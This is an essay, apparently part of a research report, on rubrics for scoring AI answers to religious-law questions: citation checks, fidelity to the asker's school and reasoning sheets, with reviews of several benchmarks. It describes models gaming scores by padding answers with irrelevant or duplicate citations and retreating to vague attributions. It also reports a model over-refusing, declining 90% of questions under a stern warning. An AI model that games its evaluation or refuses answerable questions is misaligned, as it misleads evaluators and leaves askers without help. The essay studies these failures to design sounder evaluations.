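Citations should be scored claim by claim rather than sentence by sentence. "Touch breaks ablution, with or without desire, unless there is cloth between you" contains three claims, and a source may support only two of them. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) argues that scoring whole sentences penalises sentences with several claims too heavily and favours unnaturally short ones with one claim each.

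The score should not include the number of citations. A model can easily add another reference to any answer, and in the trial by Ding and colleagues, even random citations raised readers' trust. A share is safer than a count, but adding references can also inflate a poorly defined share.

Suppose an answer rests its ruling on an invented hadith and also has one sound citation, so *P* is 1/2. The model then adds eight familiar verses about purity, correctly quoted and each supporting a pious remark. If every citation counted, *P* would rise to 9/10 while the ruling still rested on the invented hadith. The formula therefore counts only citations attached to legal claims. A jurist should mark those claims before looking at the references. Invented citations also need their own line on the score sheet, because even a well-defined share can hide one false hadith among many true ones.

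A model can also pad an answer with relevant sources, for example by naming six collections that all contain the same report. *Wyvern* (2026), a system for writing reports with references, counts a citation if it supports the claim by itself or if the claim would be unsupported without it. That rule excludes irrelevant sources, but all six collections would pass because each supports the claim by itself. A simpler rule would treat one report as one citation, however many collections the answer names, and pass it only if all those collections contain the report.

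### Answer A on the sheet

Answer A told the Shafi'i husband that touching his wife's hand had not broken his ablution. It has three citations under these rules.

| Source and the claim it serves | Existence, wording, attribution | Support | Authority for a Shafi'i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qur'an 5:6, for the words in dispute | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Ibn Abbas, for the reading "intercourse" | Pass | Pass | Pass, since the claim is about what others hold |
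| Abu Dawud and al-Nasa'i, for the ruling | Pass | Pass, on the Hanafi reading | Fail |

The answer doesn't name a book for Ibn Abbas or give hadith numbers, but a librarian could find the passages quickly. *P* is 3/3 on the first four checks and 2/3 with authority included.

Answer A makes five legal claims, three of which have the sources in the table. The other two, that some jurists say any touch breaks ablution and others say only touch with desire does, have no source. *S* is therefore 3/5 before the authority check and 2/5 after it. That drop seems small for such a serious fault, since the ruling itself no longer has a passing source. The sheet should therefore also record, on a separate line, whether the ruling has one.

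It also helps to report *P* and *S* both with and without the authority check. An answer that gives another school's ruling will usually cite that school's sources, so it would lose marks both here and under fidelity to the school. With both versions, a developer can see that Answer A's scholarship is sound but meant for a different asker. The authority check can also catch faults that the fidelity criterion misses, such as a correct Shafi'i ruling taken from a Hanafi book, which matters because authors outside a school sometimes get its position wrong, as the IslamWeb fatwa did.

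### True sources on the wrong claim, and sources nobody can check

Mushtaq and colleagues use four flags instead of five checks. They collected 150 essays on Islamic topics from GPT-4o and two Islamic systems, Ansari AI and Fanar. A judge model with tools for looking up verses and searching the web flagged each reference as confirmed, partially confirmed, unverified or refuted, and deducted points for all but the first. The average citation scores out of 5 were 3.38 for GPT-4o, 3.32 for Ansari AI and 1.82 for Fanar. For the essays on law, they were 3.20, 3.35 and 1.55. One person reviewed the judge's output and saw no need for changes, which is a limited review for a scheme of this kind.

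The logs are more useful than the averages, and they show that one flag can cover very different faults. The judge gave "refuted" to both a correct quotation of "There is no compulsion in religion" with the wrong verse number and an invented deadline for deciding to offer the Eid sacrifice. It gave "unverified" to both a quotation from the writer Mawdudi that it couldn't trace and a good web page that an essay listed but never used. Another essay called the sacrifice recommended and not obligatory, which the judge flagged as partially confirmed because Hanafis disagree. The statement is wrong for a Hanafi and right for a Shafi'i, so the flag fits neither asker. The flags would work better as possible results for each check, where "unverified" could mark a book that the librarian hasn't yet been able to consult.

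Fanar also cited a real verse, Qur'an 2:282, to show that men and women have equal capacity as witnesses. The verse concerns testimony in financial dealings, but the judge found that it does not support the claim. The link beside the citation led to a different verse, about divorce. A script that checked only the verse and its number would have passed the citation, so the scoring also needs to check whether the verse supports the claim.

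Sometimes a reference is too vague to show whether it supports the answer. Holm, in *Ethical AI in Islamic Studies*, asked four AI systems whether Islamic law lets non-Muslims drink alcohol in a Muslim-majority country. ChatGPT and DeepSeek both cited *al-Mughni*, a large legal work by Ibn Qudama, but ChatGPT said yes, under certain conditions, and DeepSeek said no. Holm had asked only for a title and an authority, and a title isn't enough to show which answer matches the book.

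Vague citations may now be more common than invented ones. *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* reports that six AI systems often omitted hadith numbers, left scholars unnamed, or wrote "Reported in Sahih Muslim" with no further detail, but that possible inventions were rare. It gives no counts, so the ranking is only rough. Specific details can also be wrong. *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), another contest in detecting errors, warns that an answer may be right on the main point but give a wrong verse number or attribution.

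If a rubric penalises wrong reference numbers but not missing ones, training will push a model towards vague attributions such as "scholars have said". The rater should therefore have a fixed time, perhaps ten minutes, to find each passage. If the search fails because the reference is too vague, the citation scores zero but still counts in the denominator of *P*, so a vague reference scores no better than a wrong one.

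### Correct answers that cite little

Answer B is correct but scores badly on *S* as it stands. It makes three claims: that touch breaks ablution, that desire makes no difference, and that touch through cloth does not break ablution. Its only source is Qur'an 5:6, which supports the first claim on the Shafi'i reading. A strict rater would give it 1/3, less than the 2/5 for Answer A, which gives the wrong ruling.

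The citation score depends on which statements need a source. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) initially expected a citation for every statement but found, on reviewing the results, that some don't need one. In religious law, the jurist who writes the answer key can decide this for each question. A man about to pray needs the ruling and perhaps one source for it. If the key requires only that source, Answer B scores 1/1, and Answer A scores 0/1 because its source for the ruling fails on authority. If the man had asked for the evidence, the key could also require a source for each condition, and a reference to al-Nawawi's *al-Majmu'* would then earn credit.

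*P* is undefined for an answer with no citations, because the formula divides by zero, so the rater should leave it blank. Full marks would teach a model never to cite, and a zero would teach it to cite anything it could find. *S* still falls if the key requires a source and the answer has none. An answer gets full marks for *S* once every claim that needs a source has one. After that, further references can't raise its score, but wrong ones can lower it.

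## Scoring fidelity to the school's established position

To score an answer for fidelity, a rater has to know what the asker's school teaches. The answer key records the school's standard ruling on each question, the conditions that belong to it, and any other views that the school's jurists take seriously. Most of the work is in writing the key, and marking an answer against it is fairly quick.

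The schools' own doctrine already provides much of the standard for scoring fidelity. Islamic Law Blog's *Scholarship in Plain English* (2017) explains that once the four Sunni schools had won recognition, around the late eleventh century, each jurist had to work in light of his school's existing doctrine. This reliance on earlier legal scholarship, called *taqlid*, also makes opinions easier to check. In a lecture summarised in the Program in Islamic Law's *Islamic Legal Genres* (2021), Mohammed Fadel argued that nobody can evaluate an opinion that rests on one jurist's independent effort, and that short manuals of a school's positions make its law predictable.

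### How a school marks its standard ruling

Shafi'i jurists call the standard ruling the *mu'tamad*, the one relied upon. According to *Analysis of the Evolution of the Qawl Muktamad*, later scholars take it to be whatever al-Nawawi and his predecessor al-Rafi'i preferred. On questions earlier jurists had not considered, later scholars take what two sixteenth-century jurists, Ibn Hajar al-Haytami and al-Ramli, agreed on.

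The manuals label these rulings with set terms. In the introduction to *Minhaj al-Talibin*, his short manual, al-Nawawi explains that his choice of term depends on whose opinion it is and how strong the opposing view is:

| | Opposing view is strong | Opposing view is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions of al-Shafi'i himself | *azhar* | *mashhur* |
| Opinions of later jurists in his school | *asahh* | *sahih* |

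These labels also help show which minority views are serious. In the *Minhaj*, a person who is touched loses ablution just as the one who touches does. Al-Nawawi labels this ruling *azhar*, so the opposing view, that only the one who touches loses it, is a serious one. Ibn Surayj's view that touch counts only with desire is not a serious alternative, because al-Nawawi dismissed it as anomalous.

The terms don't mean the same thing in every school. Malikis use *mashhur* for their standard ruling in general, so a script that searched for the word in both schools' books would mix up two meanings. Atif and colleagues note a similar problem with *wajib*, which means "obligatory" in most schools but has a narrower meaning for Hanafis, though their evaluation didn't allow for this. A key should describe in plain words what the asker must do and include the technical term as a note.

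### When the authorities disagree

Ibn Hajar and al-Ramli each wrote a commentary on the *Minhaj*, and they don't always agree. IslamQA reports that Egyptian scholars mostly relied on al-Ramli, whose book was read to him and scrutinised by 400 scholars, while those of Yemen, the Hijaz, Syria and Daghestan preferred Ibn Hajar. The standard ruling for a Shafi'i can therefore depend on where they live. If the question gives the asker's region, the answer key should use the ruling that is standard there. Otherwise, the key should give full marks for either ruling.

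Jewish law has a clearer split over legumes at Passover, because both rulings appear in the same paragraph of Karo's code, the *Shulchan Aruch*. Karo permits rice and legumes, noting that they do not become leaven. In his gloss, Isserles (the Rema) writes that Ashkenazi Jews follow the stricter custom and should not depart from it. He adds that legumes which fall into a dish don't make it forbidden, and that people may keep them in the house. An answer that tells an Ashkenazi family to clear out its rice along with its bread therefore applies the right custom too strictly.

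Karo's ruling is standard for most Sephardi Jews and Isserles's for Ashkenazi Jews, so the answer key needs an entry for each community. If the asker names no community, the best answer gives both rulings and identifies which community follows each.

Developers can also drop a disputed question. *FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI advice on moral dilemmas upholds the user's religion. It leaves out two Protestant questions on which a single answer would have misrepresented either the mainline or the evangelical wing. This is reasonable when the asker's wing is unknown. But a developer who dropped every disputed question could no longer test fidelity to a particular school, because any school's ruling would be correct on the questions that remained.

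### What an entry contains

This is a possible entry for the Shafi'i who touched his wife's hand:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Standard ruling | His ablution is broken, and he must renew it before he prays |
| Required condition | Skin touched skin, with nothing between |
| Correct but optional details | Desire makes no difference; his wife loses her ablution too; touching hair, teeth or nails does not count |
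| Accepted minority view | Only the person who touches loses ablution (no help to this man, who did the touching) |
| Wrong if given as the school's ruling | Only touch with desire counts; only deliberate touch counts |
| Source | Al-Nawawi's *Minhaj* and *al-Majmu'* |
| Record | Names of the jurists who set the entry, their region, the date |

The required condition is separate from the optional details because a rater who expected every detail would favour long answers.

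The question itself should name the school. *IslamicTurathBench* (Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues, 2026), a test drawn from 35 works of Islamic scholarship, names the school, author or book in its open questions wherever the answer depends on it. *IslamicLegalBench* supplies similar details for tasks that need them. When a question still has several right answers, *IslamicTurathBench* lists them all, as it does for 32 of its 772 open questions.

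Naming the school or religion also changes how models answer. In *LLMs and Islamic Fiqh*, Alharbi, Almarwani and Aloufi tested two models on 550 questions of Maliki law and found that GPT-4o did better when told to follow that school. In the tests by Kadous and colleagues, one line saying that the user was a practising Muslim raised the average score by about half a point on a scale from −1 to +1. A low fidelity score on a question that names no school may therefore reflect only a lack of information about the user.

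### A scale with anchors

Now suppose the wife touched her husband's hand, so the accepted minority view would help him. He says he is a Shafi'i and asks whether he still has his ablution.

| Score | What the answer gives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The standard ruling with its required condition | "You have lost your ablution too, unless something lay between your skin and hers." |
| 3 | The standard ruling without the condition | "You have lost your ablution too." |
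| 2 | An accepted minority view, labelled as one | "On a minority view in your school, only the person who touches loses ablution, so yours still holds." |
| 1 | The same view, passed off as standard | "In the Shafi'i school, only the person who touches loses ablution, so yours still holds." |
| 1 | Every view, with no choice among them | "Some jurists say you have both lost it, some say only she has, and some say neither of you has." |
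| 0 | Another school's ruling | "Touch does not break ablution, so yours still holds." |

The exact numbers matter less than their order. An answer that presents the standard ruling as standard scores 4 even if it also mentions other views, as long as it labels them correctly. A survey that identifies the Shafi'i view has chosen among the views, so it also scores 4. An answer that leaves out a condition that applies to the asker, for instance because his wife was wearing gloves, gives him the wrong ruling and scores 0. On the original question, Answer A scores 0 and Answer B scores 4.

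The unsorted list scores low because a model can write one for any question without knowing what the school holds. An admission of ignorance needs a score too. If a right answer earns 4, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" earns *a*, a model that is right with probability *p* gains by answering whenever

4*p* > *a*, that is, *p* > *a*/4.

With *a* = 1, guessing raises the model's expected score when its chance of being right is better than one in four. With *a* = 2, the chance must be better than one in two. A developer who would rather have the model refer users to their imam than guess should choose the higher value, though the model may then decline questions it could have answered.

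### FiqhQA: four schools in two languages

FiqhQA tests fidelity to a named school directly. With four schools and two languages, its 120 questions make 960 question-and-answer pairs. Atif and colleagues put them to six models, with GPT-4o as the judge. A 3 meant fully correct, a 2 partly correct and a 1 wrong. These are the shares of fully correct answers for the three best models:

| Model and language | Hanafi | Maliki | Shafi'i | Hanbali | Average |
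|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, English | 56% | 37% | 41% | 49% | 46% |
| GPT-4o, Arabic | 30% | 26% | 29% | 28% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, English | 50% | 34% | 36% | 42% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Arabic | 31% | 17% | 28% | 26% | 26% |
| Fanar, English | 35% | 35% | 42% | 35% | 37% |
| Fanar, Arabic | 31% | 23% | 28% | 29% | 28% |

All three models did worse in Arabic, although the questions were written in Arabic and then translated. GPT-4o's share of wrong answers rose only from 17% in English to 19% in Arabic, and most of its drop came from answers that went from fully to partly correct. Atif and colleagues note that an answer could get a 2 just for adding relevant but unrequested information, so the gap may partly reflect longer answers in English. A scoring key that separates required conditions from optional details would avoid this.

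GPT-4o's lead on Hanafi questions in English is too large to be chance with 120 questions per school. Atif and colleagues suspect the cause is that the web has more Hanafi material. Errors in the answer key could also explain the lead, because the team knew the Hanafi school best and corrected several entries where they noticed errors, so the other schools' entries may contain more mistakes. But those mistakes should have hurt every model, and Fanar did no better on Hanafi questions than on the others in English, so training data seems the more likely cause.

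These models are now old. On the law questions in *IslamicMMLU*, Gemini 3 Flash scored between 87% and 92% for each of the four schools. Those questions are multiple-choice and therefore easier, but the gap between schools had nearly closed.

Atif and colleagues tested abstention on a tenth of the questions by telling the three best models to say "I don't know" at the slightest doubt and threatening them with jail. In Arabic, Gemini declined 90% of the questions. Without that instruction, it had given fully or partly correct answers to 77% of the full Arabic set, so it probably declined many questions it could have helped with. In English, GPT-4o never declined and was wrong on about 45%. A sterner warning made GPT-4o more cautious but cut the share of English questions Fanar declined from 25% to 4%. The samples are small, but how often the models declined seems to have depended more on the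 wording of the warning and the language than on whether they could answer correctly.

Two annotators also marked 48 of the English answers, and two marked 48 of the Arabic ones. Agreement within each pair, where 1 is perfect, was 0.82 in English and 0.69 in Arabic. GPT-4o's marks agreed with the annotators' almost as well (0.77 and 0.68), but Claude 3.5 Haiku's agreement was only 0.46 in Arabic. So people disagreed fairly often about the Arabic answers, even with a reference answer in front of them. With three broad grades, each rater has to decide what "partly correct" means. The anchors above are meant to leave less to the rater's judgment.

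*IslamicMMLU* objects that FiqhQA's evaluation is circular because a single model wrote the answers. GPT-4o did draft the question-and-answer pairs, and it was also the judge and one of the models tested. But the rulings came from an encyclopedia and native speakers checked the drafts, so the risk lies mainly in wording, since a judge model may more easily match its own phrasing.

### The SAHM fatwa rubric

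*SAHM* has 2,000 test questions on Islamic finance, each with a reference answer condensed from a published fatwa. The fatwas come from 13 websites in seven Arab countries, with greetings and closing formulas removed. Gemini 2.5 Flash compares each answer with the reference and gives up to ten points:

| Points | Quality |
|---|---|
| 4 | The same core ruling as the reference, with its key justification |
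| 2 | Conditions, exceptions and constraints |
| 2 | No doctrinal or factual errors |
| 1 | Clear Arabic |
| 1 | Directness, and a form suitable for a fatwa |

The judge also raises a flag if the answer

- contradicts the reference,
- leaves out a critical condition,
- introduces or normalises something unlawful, such as interest,
- misleads with invented sources,
- avoids giving a clear ruling, or
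- is off topic or otherwise inappropriate.

The total is the sum of the points, and none of the flags changes it. An answer that gives the right ruling but omits a condition that could reverse it can still get 8 out of 10, with the flag shown beside the score. A developer who trained on the total alone would lose that warning.

*SAHM* describes its rubric as grading the ruling and its constraints, not how the answer reaches them, so a model may cite different evidence from the reference. This suits a fidelity criterion, because citations and reasoning are scored separately. But the instructions to the judge don't fully match this description, since they require the reference's key justification for the first four points and suggest only 0 or 1 for a bare ruling. An answer of "Yes, wash again" would therefore fail, although it states the school's position correctly.

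Two experts scored 200 answers with the same rubric. The judge's scores correlated with their average at 0.92 and typically differed from it by about 0.6 points, and the experts agreed closely with each other (0.84). This is good evidence that the judge applies the rubric much as experts do, but the sample also included questions on Shari'ah standards and financial news, so it doesn't show how closely they agree on fatwas alone. Models' average fatwa scores also ranged from 1.4 to 9.2, and a high correlation is easier to get when answers differ that much. The evidence applies only to this judge. When GPT-4o used the rubric instead, Gemma 3 27B's average fatwa score rose from 5.18 to 7.35, while Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 4.74 to 2.24.

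The experts and the judge worked from the same reference answers, so their agreement can't show whether those answers suit the asker's school. *SAHM* found that the schools agree on the answer to 74% of its 2,000 questions. Recognised schools give materially different rulings on 289 questions, or 14.4%. These differences affect 22% of questions on zakat, the annual alms, and 8% of those on interest. Hanafis, for example, require zakat on the gold jewellery a woman wears, while Shafi'is generally do not.

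For disputed questions, *SAHM* includes valid alternatives in the reference and describes the rubric as accepting any legitimate ruling. The judge's instructions don't mention this, so the judge has to infer it from the reference. Accepting any legitimate ruling is fair to someone who hasn't named a school, but an answer telling a Shafi'i to pay zakat on her jewellery could score full marks even though it gives another school's ruling.

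*SAHM* also argues that low scores reflect real mistakes and not differences between schools. In a random sample of 500 errors from across its tasks, two annotators attributed 25.2% to wrong rulings, about 12% to fabricated evidence and 2% to misquoted hadith. But they judged each error against the reference answer, so if the reference followed one school and the model another, they could easily have recorded a wrong ruling. Fabricated evidence is a fault in any school, but the figure for wrong rulings doesn't show whether the model made a mistake or followed a different school.

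### When the key is wrong

An error in the key makes raters mark down correct answers. If a key writer copied IslamWeb's mistake about desire, Answer B would lose marks for saying "with or without desire", while an answer that told the man his ablution was still valid because he felt no desire would score 4.

A few such errors in a test have little effect on the average score. An expert corrected the marking guidance for four of the 48 Jewish scenarios that Kadous and colleagues used, and the average scores changed by less than they would have if the judges had marked again without the corrections. Errors do more harm in training. If 30 of 1,000 entries are wrong, a model that knows the school's positions perfectly scores at most 97%, and it can gain the last 3% only by learning the errors. It may then repeat them on related questions.

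Errors in answer keys are common enough to plan for. A professor at Al-Azhar University reviewed 213 of the law questions in *IslamicMMLU* and rejected three, two of them because they attributed a ruling to the wrong school. If that rate held for all 4,000, nearly 40 would have the same error.

Gaben and colleagues used models to find such errors. Before release, they flagged questions on which strong models scored badly or two judge models disagreed, along with answers that didn't fit their source passage. Experts reviewed all 462 flagged questions, leaving 350 unchanged and correcting 112. The corrections included revising 78 reference answers and changing the correct option in 12 multiple-choice questions. Because three in four flags were false alarms, a developer should never change the key based on the models' output alone. The method also misses any error that the models share with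 the key, which is more likely the more widely the mistake has spread online.

### Who may fix the key

A fluent reader of Arabic can check that an answer key matches its source, but a jurist trained in the school is needed to decide whether that source gives the school's standard ruling. Gaben and colleagues had professors check questions in their own fields. Kadous and colleagues name the reviewers and state their qualifications for three of their eight question sets. A developer could have one jurist draft each entry from the school's ranked manuals and a second check it without seeing any model's answer. Raters who disagree with an entry should be able to challenge it, but they should mark by it until the jurists change it, so that all raters use the same key.

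When a user names a school, the answer key should contain only that school's ruling, because that is the ruling he asked for. *IslamicMMLU* also accepts only one option when its question names a school. If the user hasn't named a school, *IslamicMMLU* is right that a model makes no error by following a different school from the one the test expected, because the schools are equally valid. It therefore includes 800 questions with four correct options, one from each school, to see which school a model favours. GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali answer 35.6% of the time, but after a correction for testing 26 models, only Claude Opus 4.5 had a statistically significant preference.

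A harder objection is that even one school has no single position. Its jurists disagree, and a good mufti may depart from the standard ruling to spare someone hardship, as Ab. Ghani does in his advice to Shafi'i pilgrims at the Kaaba. The scale can accommodate such departures. An answer that states the Shafi'i rule and then explains that some scholars let pilgrims follow another view would score 4, and only an answer that hid the departure would score badly. Still, the key favours the jurists whose books became standard, and someone who thinks Ibn Surayj was right cannot record that view on the score sheet.

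Standard rulings also change. *Islamic Jurisprudence, Islamic Law, and Modernity*, Eriouiche's review of a book by Fadel, describes taqlid as a way for schools to make controlled changes to their law as well as to preserve it. In 2015 the law committee of Judaism's Conservative movement permitted legumes at Passover for Ashkenazi Jews as well. An answer key that listed only "Ashkenazi: forbidden" would still be right for an Orthodox asker, but a correct answer to a member of the Conservative movement would lose points.

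## Scoring the soundness of legal reasoning

An answer can give a school's ruling for a reason that the school rejects. Suppose a third answer, Answer C, tells the Shafi'i husband, "Yes, wash again, because touching your wife arouses desire." It would score 3 out of 4 for fidelity, since it gives the standard ruling and leaves out only the condition about cloth. But if he brushes her hand the next morning and feels nothing, he will conclude from Answer C that he can pray without washing, which his school doesn't allow.

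### What makes reasoning sound

When the ruling is settled, reasoning counts as sound if it starts from the school's rule, names the cause that the school gives, applies them validly to the asker's facts, and takes no step from a rival school's method. The rater doesn't have to decide whether the school's argument is convincing.

The effective cause (*'illa* in Arabic) is the feature of a case that triggers the rule. For example, the Prophet forbade trading wheat for a larger amount of wheat. Hanafis say the rule applies because both sides of the trade are the same kind of goods, sold by weight or volume. Shafi'is say it applies because wheat is food. An answer that forbids the trade gives the right ruling in both schools, whichever cause it names. But Hanafis also forbid trading iron for a larger amount of iron, while Shafi'is allow it, so a Shafi'i who had learned the Hanafi cause would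 wrongly conclude that the iron trade is forbidden.

Jurists usually distinguish the cause of a rule from the wisdom behind it. For example, a traveller may shorten some prayers. The cause is the journey and the wisdom is relief from hardship, so someone who travels in comfort may still shorten them, but someone exhausted at home may not. Answer C confuses cause with wisdom. Concern about desire may be part of why the rule exists, but skin contact triggers it. For many rules of worship, jurists give no cause beyond the text itself. The answer key should say so for those rules, and an answer that invents a cause should fail.

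### A sheet for marking each step

*LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) describes issue, rule, application and conclusion as a common framework for legal reasoning. A scoring sheet for religious law can use the first three parts and add checks on the cause and the method. It leaves out the conclusion because the fidelity criterion already scores the ruling.

| Step | The answer passes if | Answer A | Answer B |
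|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | It uses the facts in the question and corrects any false assumption | Fail: ignores that he is a Shafi'i | Pass |
| Rule | It states the rule that the school applies | Fail: states the Hanafi rule | Pass |
| Cause | It names the feature that triggers the rule in that school | Fail: names none | Pass: skin contact |
| Application | The ruling follows from the reasons given | Pass | Pass |
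| Method | It uses only evidence and arguments that the school accepts | Fail: relies on the report of the kiss | Pass |

When scoring citations, the rater stops at the first failure, but when scoring reasoning, the rater marks every step and judges the application as if the earlier steps were correct. Answer A passes on application because, if a kiss leaves ablution intact, so does the touch of a hand. Its logic is adequate but belongs to another school. Even a Hanafi teacher would want more from it, since it gives no reason for calling one view "weightier" and no definite reading of the verse. Answer C passes every step except the cause.

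A short answer will leave some steps unstated, so the key should list the steps an answer must state. The rater can pass any other missing step if the answer leaves only one reasonable way to fill it in.

Models make similar errors in inheritance law. *Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning* (Bouchekif, Rashwani and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about inheritance. Two models scored above 90% and four below 50%. The recurring errors were misunderstanding the family's situation, applying a rule wrongly and not knowing the law, which correspond to the sheet's steps for facts, application and rule. But a multiple-choice test can't detect when a model picks the right option for the wrong reason.

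### Changing one fact

A rater can accept a plausible cause for a ruling without noticing that it is the wrong one. Changing a fact in the question makes the mistake easier to see.

1. The jurist who writes the key chooses two facts to change, one that alters the school's ruling and one that doesn't. He takes both new rulings from the school's manuals.
2. The rater applies the answer's reason, exactly as written, to the changed facts.
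3. The answer passes on a changed fact if its reason gives the school's ruling both before and after the change.

These are the results for the husband's question, with a third change added for comparison:

| Changed fact | Shafi'i ruling on his ablution | Answer A's reason gives | Answer B's reason gives | Answer C's reason gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He wore gloves | Intact | Intact | Intact | Broken |
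| He felt no desire | Broken | Intact | Broken | Intact |
| He touched his sister's hand | Intact | Intact | No ruling | Intact |

Answer A matches the school twice, but only because its reason leads to "intact" every time. It earns no credit for these matches under step 3 because its original ruling was wrong. Answer C gives the wrong result for both gloves and desire.

The sister is a poor choice for this question because Answer B states its rule only for husband and wife, and so gives no ruling on her. Its reading of "touched women", taken alone, would wrongly include her, but marking the answer down for this would push models to list every exception. The key should therefore change only facts that the answer's rule ought to cover, such as gloves and desire.

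The criterion's score can be the share of all checks passed:

*Q* = (steps passed + changed facts passed) / (steps required + changed facts tested)

With five steps and two changed facts, Answer A scores 1/7, Answer B 7/7 and Answer C 4/7.

Inheritance cases allow an exact test of legal reasoning. If a woman dies and leaves a husband, her mother, two half-brothers on her mother's side and a full brother, the Hanafi school gives her husband a half, her mother a sixth and the half-brothers a third between them. These fixed shares use up the estate, so the full brother, who takes only what remains, gets nothing. An answer might reach the same division for the wrong reason, by saying that the half-brothers exclude him. Without the husband, the fixed shares would come to 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2, and the full brother should receive the other half, but the answer's reason would still give him nothing. Malikis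 and Shafi'is let the full brother share the half-brothers' third in the original case, since he has the same mother. An answer to a Hanafi that used this argument would fail the method check.

A developer can also put the changed question to the model in a new conversation. This tests the model's knowledge of the law, whereas the paper test examines the reason it gave the asker. If the model's answer to the man names desire as the cause, but the model gives the correct ruling for a case in which he felt none, it has probably learned the rulings without being able to explain them.

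The test is limited because religious law contains exceptions that don't follow from any general reason. A school may exempt a case because of a particular text, or because strict analogy would lead to a harsh result. A rater who works out the changed ruling by logic alone could therefore mark a correct answer wrong. The key should include only changed cases that the manuals cover.

### How IslamicLegalBench scored reasoning

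*IslamicLegalBench*, from February 2026, is the broadest test of reasoning in Islamic law so far. An expert drew its 718 items, which cover 13 kinds of task, from 38 legal works across seven schools, two of them Shi'i. Most items test recall, such as who wrote a book or whether it covers a topic. Only 97 belong to the four most demanding tasks: explaining the rationale for a ruling, applying a principle to a new case, comparing schools, and linking a ruling to a legal maxim.

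OpenAI's o3 compared each answer with a reference and scored it 2 if correct, 1 if partly correct, 0 if incorrect and −1 if the model refused to answer. The −1 is only a label, since *IslamicLegalBench* describes refusal as relatively good behaviour and reports it separately. A developer who used these scores as rewards would penalise a model more for refusing than for giving a wrong ruling.

Two experts in Islamic law, working independently, also graded 140 answers from the seven harder tasks without seeing o3's scores. Their agreement with each other, corrected for chance, was 0.73 on the scores and 0.72 on whether an answer contained invented material. On the scores, o3's agreement with the two experts was 0.78 and 0.84, higher than their agreement with each other. It evidently applied the written instructions much as the experts did. But as with *SAHM*, the graders used the same references,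 so their agreement doesn't show that the references are right.

*IslamicLegalBench* graded only final answers because it had no reference reasoning to compare with the models' reasoning. When a model showed its reasoning, the grader, o3, could use it as context but didn't score it. This approach suits a test of what askers receive, since they rely on the explanation they are given, but it doesn't show how the model reached its ruling.

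Another 51 questions contained a false assumption. One says that a marriage contract needs four male witnesses and asks what happens if only three are present. A good answer first corrects the number, since two men, or one man and two women, are enough. Without worked examples in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 3 of the 51 assumptions, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 5, GPT-5 accepted 9 and gpt-oss-120b accepted 41. But 45 of the questions misstate a book's school, author or century, and only six misstate a legal condition, so the results mostly show whether the models know the books. A developer who wants to test the facts step would need more questions like the one about witnesses.

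### Do models explain better than they recall?

All nine models did better at explaining the rationale for a ruling than at listing the exact conditions for a transaction. These are the shares of fully correct answers for five of them, without worked examples:

| Model | Listing conditions | Explaining the rationale |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44% | 79% |
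| DeepSeek R1 | 26% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3% | 29% |

GPT-5's percentages correspond to 15 of 34 lists and 52 of 63 explanations. The 34 lists include six false-premise questions about conditions. Even if GPT-5 got all six wrong, it scored only 54% on the other 28. Those six questions therefore can't account for the whole gap between lists and explanations, which has more than one possible cause.

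*IslamicLegalBench* argues that models can discuss general principles without knowing the exact text. The list questions asked models to recall the conditions in a particular book without access to it. GPT-5 also scored just 40% on another task that depends on exact recall, naming the other jurists an author cites. Newer models, or models with a search tool, might do much better on the lists without reasoning any better.

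The grading may also have been more lenient toward explanations. *IslamicLegalBench* describes two of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers about the same Hanafi manual. When the model listed the conditions for a forward sale, it included two that weren't in the reference, and the benchmark counted both as hallucinated. When it explained why one can't sell a debt for another debt, it added "instability of obligations", which wasn't in the reference either, but it still got full marks. The benchmark's rules allow additions that don't affect the core of an answer, and an extra reason is easier to excuse than an extra condition. Because the benchmark judges hallucinations only against the reference, it would also penalize a genuine condition that the reference omits.

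Lists are also harder because they have more elements to get right. If a model gets each required element right 90% of the time, independently, it will complete a six-element list 0.9⁶ ≈ 53% of the time and a two-element explanation 0.9² = 81% of the time. This difference is enough to produce much of GPT-5's gap, even with no difference in its knowledge or in the grader's strictness.

Some questions also give away part of the answer. One sample question asks the model to explain the rationale behind a rule and connect it to *munaza'a*, or dispute. Another quotes the maxim that intentions count for more than words in contracts, then asks for the reasoning behind it. Llama 3.1 8B scored 59% on the 17 questions about maxims but got only one of the 34 lists right, so it probably did not have a good grasp of legal reasoning.

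The 83% is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5 reasons well about Islamic law. It shows that GPT-5's explanations usually contained the points in the reference. A developer could find out how much the graders' leniency contributed to the score by giving them a mix of plain correct explanations and fluent ones with the wrong cause, such as a longer version of Answer C. The changed-fact test would also help, because an explanation that gives the wrong ruling when a fact changes would fail however many extra reasons it included.

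### Rubrics for secular law

Researchers in secular law have tried both detailed checklists and general scales. *PRBench* (2025) has more than 1,100 tasks in law and finance and over 19,000 expert-written criteria, about 17 per task. It found that models often reached conclusions through incomplete or opaque reasoning, which a mark for the conclusion alone would miss. *BenGER* (2026), a test of German law, uses the same ten scales for every long answer. It scores the correctness of the result separately from the application of rules to facts, so an answer can do well on one and badly on the other.

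A detailed checklist leaves less to the rater's judgment, but experts have to write a new one for every question, and an answer can score well by mentioning all the right points without connecting them. General scales take less work to write, but two raters may understand "quality of application" differently. The reasoning sheet is a compromise. Its five steps are the same for every question, and the key for each question has seven short entries, one for each step and one for each of the two changed facts.

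Long guidelines also cost more to apply. *GreekBarBench* (2025) notes that a benchmark based on Brazil's bar exams gave its judge model the official marking guidelines. These were so complex that the benchmark needed an expensive judge model, and testing each system cost about $50.

*LEXam* (2025) draws on 340 law exams in Swiss, European and international law and aims to assess the process as well as the outcome. But *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) points out that the dataset supplies reference answers without step-by-step reasoning. A judge with only one reference answer may mark down a different but equally sound argument. In religious law, jurists of one school often support the same ruling with several arguments, so the answer key should list every argument they accept.

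### Do jurists agree less about reasoning than about rulings?

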